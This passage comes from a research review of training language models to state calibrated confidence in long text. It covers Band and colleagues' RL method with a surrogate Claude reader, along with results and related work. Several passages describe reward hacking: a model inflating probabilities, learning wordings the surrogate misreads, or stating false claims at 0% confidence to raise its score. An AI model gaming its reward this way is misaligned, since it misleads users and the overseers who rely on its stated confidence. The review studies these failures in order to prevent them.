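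The idea resembles the ensembles in Band's Oxford work, except that the votes come from repeated attempts by one model. It makes sense only if a model repeats true claims more often than false ones. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) later found good evidence that models with only pretraining do this. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. For pretrained models between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters, this confidence matched accuracy well when the models answered in a word or a sentence. It no longer did after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, or when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Band's team sampled from the plain pretrained Llama without step-by-step reasoning, as in the cases where confidence matched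 accuracy, but Nakkiran and colleagues did not test whole paragraphs.

Frequency is still a rough guide. Eight samples give frequencies only in steps of 12.5 percentage points, and a model that has learned a common misconception may well repeat it in all eight. Training doesn't compare the claims with the true answers until the second stage.

### Decision-based reinforcement learning

In the second stage, the model practises on 40,000 further TriviaQA questions:

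1. The model receives the request and writes a paragraph.
2. A reader receives the original question and the paragraph, and assigns probabilities to the possible answers.
3. The reward is the logarithm of the probability on the true answer.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the model so that paragraphs with higher rewards become more likely.

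The team built a surrogate reader from smaller models because human readers would be far too slow and calling a commercial model for every paragraph would be expensive. They had Claude act as the reader on a separate set of 20,000 questions and trained the smaller models to imitate its forecasts. The surrogate reader has two parts because no network can output a probability for every possible string of words. The first part, a 3-billion-parameter model, lists the answers that the paragraph offers to the question. The second, which started as a copy of the summary-distilled Llama, gives each listed answer a probability separately. Any answer not on the list gets zero. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the team treated probabilities below 0.0001 as 0.0001, which limits the worst score to about −9.2.

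Claude was told to ignore anything it already knew about the answer. Otherwise, it could have put 99% on *Treasure Island* however bad the paragraph was, and the reward would have reflected Claude's knowledge instead of what Llama had written.

A surrogate reader also gives the model opportunities for reward hacking, which means raising the score without the improvement that the score is supposed to measure. The full objective therefore includes two penalties:

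$$\log \tilde f(x,z)_y \;-\; \lambda\,\Bigl|\,1-\sum_{y'} \tilde f(x,z)_{y'}\Bigr| \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(z\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(z\mid q)}$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the surrogate reader, $\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the model as summary distillation left it.

The middle term is the normalisation penalty. The surrogate reader rates each answer separately, so its probabilities don't have to add up to 1. In the example with answers A and B, a paragraph that led it to give both 90% would score −0.11 whichever was right, much better than the −0.56 for an honest paragraph. But the probabilities would add up to 1.8, and with the team's value of $\lambda = 5$, the penalty would be 5 × 0.8 = 4. Band and colleagues prove that any $\lambda$ above 1 makes honest forecasts the best choice again. Inflating the probabilities so that they add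 up to $Z$ instead of 1 can gain at most $\log Z$, which is less than the penalty of $\lambda(Z - 1)$. Letting them add up to less than 1 lowers the score and also incurs the penalty.

The last term, the KL penalty, grows as the model's writing moves away from that of the summary-distilled model. The surrogate reader is a neural network and makes mistakes, so with long training the model could learn odd wordings that the surrogate treats as strong support for the right answer but a person would not. The penalty, with $\beta = 0.1$, discourages such wordings. The team also found that adding a constant of 5 to every reward reduced reward hacking. They don't explain why, and a constant does not change which forecast scores best. As a further safeguard, they took the five saved versions of the model with the highest rewards, had Claude read their output on 1,000 other questions, and kept the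 version with the lowest calibration error.

### Objections to the definition and the objective

Calibration here is relative to a reader, so the same paragraph can be calibrated for one person and not for another. If one reader takes "likely" to mean 75% and another takes it to mean 60%, at most one of them can be calibrated on the claims that use it. Under this definition, any language model is also linguistically calibrated for a reader who ignores its text and makes calibrated forecasts from their own knowledge. The experiments address this problem by telling readers to ignore their background knowledge, but people don't read that way in practice. Band and colleagues reply that they are interested in users who rely heavily on the model, and that many of its confidence statements are percentages, which leave little room for interpretation. They leave the vaguer phrases to future work,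 which could adapt the wording to particular groups of users.

Using Claude in place of people adds another risk. According to *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), many language models translate phrases of uncertainty into numbers much as people do on average, but with less variation. They are also more likely than people to be influenced by their own beliefs about a statement when estimating the speaker's confidence. A surrogate reader trained on forecasts with this bias could learn to give true claims too much probability and false ones too little, even with the instruction to ignore prior knowledge.

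The training questions are a proxy for the decisions users face. Each paragraph's reward depends on one trivia question, which is easy to guess from the request. A paragraph about tanagers, for instance, is scored on whether the reader learns that a tanager is a bird. The model's 75% confidence that tanagers eat insects and fruit has no direct effect on the reward, so training does little to make that figure accurate. Band and his co-authors acknowledge that trivia is only a proxy and suggest collecting more representative questions. Their method would not need to change, because it accepts any pairs of questions and answers.

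In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) object to hedging itself because hedged answers are often hard to use in other tasks. They propose that a model make a less specific claim when it is unsure, such as giving a decade instead of a year. This suits a user who needs one statement to act on. But a doctor choosing between treatments is probably better off with the probabilities, since a vaguer diagnosis may not indicate which one to choose.

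The theorem that links linguistic calibration to good decisions assumes that, given the question, the answer is statistically independent of the query and the text. This assumption can fail, for example when the question is "What is the correct diagnosis of the patient?" and only the query describes the patient, so the query contains a lot of information about the answer. Band and colleagues present the assumption as a technical condition and don't defend it, but their proof uses it only in the last step, to simplify the result. Without that step, the same guarantees hold for the answers that actually go with each question and text.

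A more serious problem is that the reward guarantees calibration only at its maximum. A trivia question has one fixed answer, so the model reaches the maximum only if its readers are certain and right every time. A model with 7 billion parameters won't achieve that, and below the maximum a better score doesn't always mean better calibration. In the two-answer example, a model that gives 75% confidence and is right 75% of the time scores −0.56 on average, while an overconfident model that gives 99% and is right 95% of the time scores higher, at −0.24. Band and his co-authors concede this in principle, but reply that researchers have often recalibrated classifiers by optimising scores of this kind, and that in practice this brings confidence close to accuracy.

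*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that training on a proper score can produce a badly calibrated model even when a perfectly calibrated one was available. It also proves that a model is close to calibrated exactly when no simple adjustment of its probabilities would improve its score much. For the overconfident model above, changing every 99% to 95% would raise the average score from −0.24 to −0.20. Training that left no such simple improvement would have made this change. However, the proof is for models that output a probability directly. Llama has to express the change in words, the KL penalty discourages changes in wording, and the surrogate reader may misread the result, so the theory makes good calibration plausible here but does not guarantee it.

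## How well the stated confidence holds up

Theory gives no guarantee for Band's method, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. Band and colleagues tested their version of Llama 2 7B on questions it had not seen in training. As in training, the model wrote a paragraph for each question, and a reader used the paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers. Accuracy is how often the reader's top answer was right, and the expected calibration error (ECE) compares accuracy with the reader's confidence in that answer.

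The questions came from four sets: 11,313 from TriviaQA, which also supplied the training questions; 10,638 from the quiz show Jeopardy; 13,679 from SciQ, which contains science exam questions; and 1,515 from BioASQ, which contains biomedical questions written by experts. Claude acted as the reader for all four sets, and human readers also judged paragraphs for 1,008 of the TriviaQA questions. In a fifth test, the models wrote biographies of 500 people from Wikipedia, and the researchers scored each factual claim separately.

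The main comparison is with a "factuality model", also Llama 2 7B, which was trained by reinforcement learning on the same questions but rewarded only for whether its paragraph gave the correct answer. One Jeopardy question was about what Hiram Percy Maxim, inventor of the car muffler, invented for guns (the silencer). The factuality model answered, without hedging, that he invented the Maxim machine gun. The calibrated model gave a 50% chance to the Maxim gun, 25% to the silencer and 25% to the machine gun. A user who answers only when more than 70% confident would answer wrongly after reading the factuality model's paragraph but abstain after reading the calibrated model's. However, the Maxim gun is a machine gun, so a user who noticed this would add the two figures, get 75%, and still answer wrongly.

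The results for the three main versions of Llama were:

| Test | Factuality model: accuracy (%) | ECE | Summary distillation only: accuracy (%) | ECE | Full method: accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6 | 0.404 | 57.4 | 0.163 | 60.1 | 0.116 |
| TriviaQA, simulated reader | 63.3 | 0.367 | 61.0 | 0.166 | 64.7 | 0.108 |
| Jeopardy, simulated reader | 64.1 | 0.359 | 62.5 | 0.162 | 65.7 | 0.088 |
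| SciQ, simulated reader | 56.1 | 0.439 | 54.9 | 0.313 | 56.9 | 0.213 |
| BioASQ, simulated reader | 38.0 | 0.620 | 38.5 | 0.389 | 38.9 | 0.342 |
| Biographies, per claim | 39.9 | 0.601 | 44.5 | 0.301 | 46.8 | 0.266 |

### Fairer comparisons

The factuality model's ECE is almost exactly its error rate. On TriviaQA, for example, 36.7% of its answers were wrong and its ECE was 0.367. The model does not hedge, so the researchers set the simulated reader's confidence in its answers to 100%, which makes the gap between confidence and accuracy equal to the share of wrong answers. When human readers chose their own confidence figures, the ECE again matched the error rate, with 40.4% of answers wrong and an ECE of 0.404. The 100% figure therefore fairly describes how people read unhedged text when asked to take it literally.

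It also means that almost any hedging would have lowered the ECE, even the same "I am 63% sure" after every answer. Band and colleagues checked for this by plotting accuracy at each level of confidence. On TriviaQA, the calibrated model used a wide range of confidence levels, and its accuracy stayed close to its confidence throughout.

The model after summary distillation alone is a fairer comparison, because it hedges too. Its ECE on TriviaQA is 0.166, so summary distillation accounts for more than three-quarters of the drop from 0.367 to 0.108. Reinforcement learning accounts for the rest, and it raised accuracy by almost four percentage points. It lowered the ECE in every test. The evidence from human readers is a little weaker, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two models (0.135 to 0.192 and 0.091 to 0.145) overlap.

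The researchers also tried skipping the training and had Claude summarise eight of Llama's drafts for each test question, as in summary distillation. This gave an ECE of 0.112 on TriviaQA, about the same as the trained model's 0.108, but 0.295 on SciQ, compared with the trained model's 0.213. The trained model was therefore at least as well calibrated as the procedure it learned from.

Training mattered less for a stronger model. With eight examples of hedged summaries in its prompt, GPT-4 answered 80.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.119. With the same approach, the untrained Llama had an ECE of 0.257. Simply asking GPT-4 to indicate its uncertainty hardly helped on TriviaQA, where its ECE fell from 0.220 to 0.212. On biographies, its ECE fell from 0.282 to 0.210, which is better than the calibrated Llama's 0.266.

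### Unfamiliar topics

The calibrated model's ECE was roughly twice as high on SciQ as on TriviaQA and three times as high on BioASQ. Its accuracy fell from 65% on TriviaQA to 57% on SciQ and 39% on BioASQ. ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and it equals that gap if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. If that was the case here, the model's average confidence was about 76%, 78% and 73% respectively, so it barely changed as the questions got harder. Part of the BioASQ calibration error may come from a strict scoring rule, which treats a paragraph that offers no answer as a wrong answer given with 100% confidence.

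For one BioASQ question, the model had to name the type of GTPase (a kind of enzyme) that amino acids need to activate a protein complex called mTORC1. It gave a 70% chance to mTORC1 itself, which the question had already named as the complex being activated, 20% to another enzyme, and 10% to the right answer, Rag GTPases. The model's paragraph looks properly cautious because it lists three candidates with a percentage for each, and a reader without biomedical training would have no reason to distrust the 70%.

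The method still transfers to some extent. Although it was trained only on trivia, it had the lowest expected calibration error of the Llama-based methods on every dataset. But a user in a specialised field can't assume that claims given 70% confidence will be right as often as they were on TriviaQA.

### Biographies and vague claims

The biography test is the only one that checks confidence throughout a text. Claude split each biography into separate claims, removed the subjective ones, and checked the others against Wikipedia. It also gave each claim a confidence figure. Where the text used words instead of percentages, Claude used a list based on a study of how people interpret such phrases. The list equates "likely" with 75% and "possible" with 30%.

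Accuracy also rose here, from 39.9% for the factuality model to 46.8%. Summary distillation alone reached 44.5%, even though nothing in that stage rewards correct answers. Band and colleagues attribute this to the models making more claims that are true but less precise. In a biography of the drug trafficker Griselda Blanco, for example, the factuality model wrote that the FBI put her on its ten most wanted list in 1985. The calibrated model wrote that she had been arrested multiple times and imprisoned, and that it did not know the details. Vague claims are more likely to be true, and each counts as much toward accuracy as a precise one. The rise in accuracy therefore does not show that the model had gained knowledge about the people, and the biographies may have become less informative.

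### What the human readers did

The human test matters because Claude helped to train the model and then acted as the reader in the main tests. The ECE was 0.108 with Claude as the reader and a similar 0.116 with human readers, which suggests that the model did not just learn to write for Claude.

The researchers told the human readers to take the text literally, though, and to ignore what they already knew. They also showed them the correct answer, because the readers had to judge whether the paragraph's top answer matched it. Seeing the correct answer could have influenced how much confidence the readers read into a vague phrase, although most of the confidence statements that answered the question were percentages.

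The researchers also screened the readers heavily. Of 117 crowdworkers, 32 passed a first test, and the researchers chose the best 15 after a second. They later removed five of the 15, along with their labels, because those readers' agreement with Claude had dropped sharply. Removing people for disagreeing with Claude will tend to make human and simulated results look more alike, although the five may have become careless. Among the remaining readers, two people's confidence figures for the calibrated model's text had a correlation of 0.886 in a small sample. The correlation between people and Claude was only 0.626. The overall ECEs still match because ECE averages over many answers.

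### Scoring every sentence

Band's reward checks only one answer per paragraph. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, reward every sentence instead. Their models write a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence, and a fact-checking model estimates how much of the sentence is true. If $c$ is the stated confidence and $f$ the estimated truth, both scaled to between 0 and 1, the core of the reward is

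$$f\log c + (1-f)\log(1-c)$$

The results support Band's finding that reinforcement learning improves calibration beyond what supervised finetuning achieves. On biographies, a Llama 3 8B model had a calibration error of 0.261 after finetuning alone, measured with a version of ECE that allows for partly true sentences. The two reinforcement learning methods reduced it to 0.111 and 0.061. These figures are not comparable with Band's 0.266, because the base model is newer and was trained on fact-checked descriptions of people and things, which are much closer to biographies than trivia is.

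This reward seems vulnerable to the trick described earlier, in which a model writes something certainly false and gives it 0% confidence. Zhang and colleagues add further rewards for informative text and report that their models' answers kept their length and factual accuracy.

*LoVeC* leaves Band's method out of its comparisons on the grounds that confidence expressed in words does not suit automated, quantitative testing. That seems too strong, since Band's biography test was automated and quantitative. It used Claude to turn phrases into numbers, although the result then depends on how Claude interprets the phrases. The two methods still have not been compared directly. *LoVeC*'s scores are easier for software to use, while Band's text can spread probability over several answers to one question. *LoGU* (2024) takes a simpler approach and trains models to flag uncertain claims in long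 text, without degrees of confidence.

### Accuracy and calibration in one reward

For short answers, Damani and colleagues avoid the trick by using the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model gets 1 point for a correct answer and loses the Brier score. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence therefore earns 0. An answer that is right with probability $p$, stated with confidence $p$, earns on average

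$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This is positive for any answer that could be right and rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its confidence honestly.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small open-weight model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, produced 63.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.37. The ECE again equals the error rate, as expected from a model that is nearly always certain. Adding the Brier score cut the ECE to 0.03 at 62.1% accuracy. The AUC, here the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, rose from 0.50, no better than guessing, to 0.69. On six other sets of questions, the ECE was 0.21 with the Brier score and 0.46 after ordinary training. As with Band's model, calibration was much weaker away from the training data.

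Later work found problems with this kind of training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, on mathematics problems, standard reinforcement learning improved ECE but worsened AUC as training went on. The models produced only a few different confidence values for each question, so they had little chance to learn which were accurate. Finetuning them first to use a wider range fixed much of this, and Band's summary distillation serves a similar purpose.

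Liu and Wang (2026) found in *Think Through Uncertainty* that a single reward for accuracy and calibration led to severe overconfidence in long text. As a model's claims become more accurate, the easiest way to raise such a reward is to state high confidence in all of them. They therefore train calibration and accuracy separately. The model first learns from pairs of outputs with the same claims but different confidence figures, and then learns to make more accurate claims through training that leaves the confidence figures alone. On biographies, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but the ECE also rose, from 0.124 for the original model to 0.189, so separating the two goals did not prevent a trade-off on this task. Band's single reward improved both accuracy and ECE, perhaps because its readers assign probabilities to competing answers, so that high confidence in a wrong answer takes probability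 away from the right one.

### Vaguer claims and better-chosen hedges

Jiang and colleagues deliberately produce the kind of vague claims that were a side effect in Band's biographies. For each question, they sample 100 answers from a model, group those that mean the same thing, and start from the most common group. They then add similar answers step by step and have GPT-4o write a claim that covers each larger set. They use questions with known answers to find how vague the claims must be to reach a chosen accuracy, and the method guarantees that accuracy, with high probability, on similar questions.

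On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the rewritten answers of a small Llama model were more accurate than GPT-4o's own answers. The comparison favors the small model, because GPT-4o did the rewriting and the researchers changed the grading to accept answers less specific than the reference. The approach can also go badly wrong. A model they trained to do the rewriting itself changed a claim that Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994 to one that he was born in 1994, which is sensible. But when they asked for more certainty, it wrote that he was born on a day that is not a common birthdate. The original date with a stated confidence of 40% would have been more informative.

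Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, keep the hedges but account for people interpreting them differently. They represent a phrase such as "probably" by a range of probabilities instead of a single number, and the range is wider the more readers disagree about what the phrase means. Their system estimates how confident an answer should be, corrects this estimate using questions with known answers, finds the hedging phrases whose ranges fit best, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. The original model doesn't need retraining, so unlike Band's method, the system could work with commercial models that users can't finetune.

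The best version cut calibration error by 45% to 59% on three sets of questions. Its confidence was based on how many of 20 sampled answers agreed, which is close to the idea behind summary distillation. However, the "readers" were three language models, and earlier research found that models vary less than people in how they interpret such phrases. The answers were also short, and the baselines did not include Band's model.

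### How people and newer models behave

Calibrated text helps only if people act on it sensibly, and Band's study didn't have readers make any decisions. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) argues that measuring calibration is often not enough to understand the risk of overreliance, and that researchers should observe what people do. It cites experiments in which people play games with an AI system and choose when to rely on it, and a finding that people trust a system more when it expresses medium uncertainty. That finding suggests that people may react to the style of a hedge as well as to the number. Percentages don't solve this, because people also struggle to reason with numerical probabilities, as Yeh and colleagues point out.

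The models in Band's tables are old, and newer models may not be better calibrated just because they are more capable. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (2024) found that larger models were not necessarily better calibrated. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that training on right-or-wrong rewards, now the usual way to improve reasoning, can make calibration worse while accuracy rises, because these rewards penalize a confident mistake no more than a cautious one.

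The closest evidence on recent frontier models comes from forecasting, where a model estimates the chance of a future event. A survey by Xu et al. (2026), *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describes a 14-billion-parameter model that matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains a forecasting agent with proper scoring rules on events whose outcomes are now known, scoring its predictions at several dates before each outcome. Forecasting also avoids a weakness of trivia tests, where a reader may already know the answer. But these systems give a probability for one question at a time, so their results provide little evidence about whether a current model's confidence is reliable across a whole paragraph.
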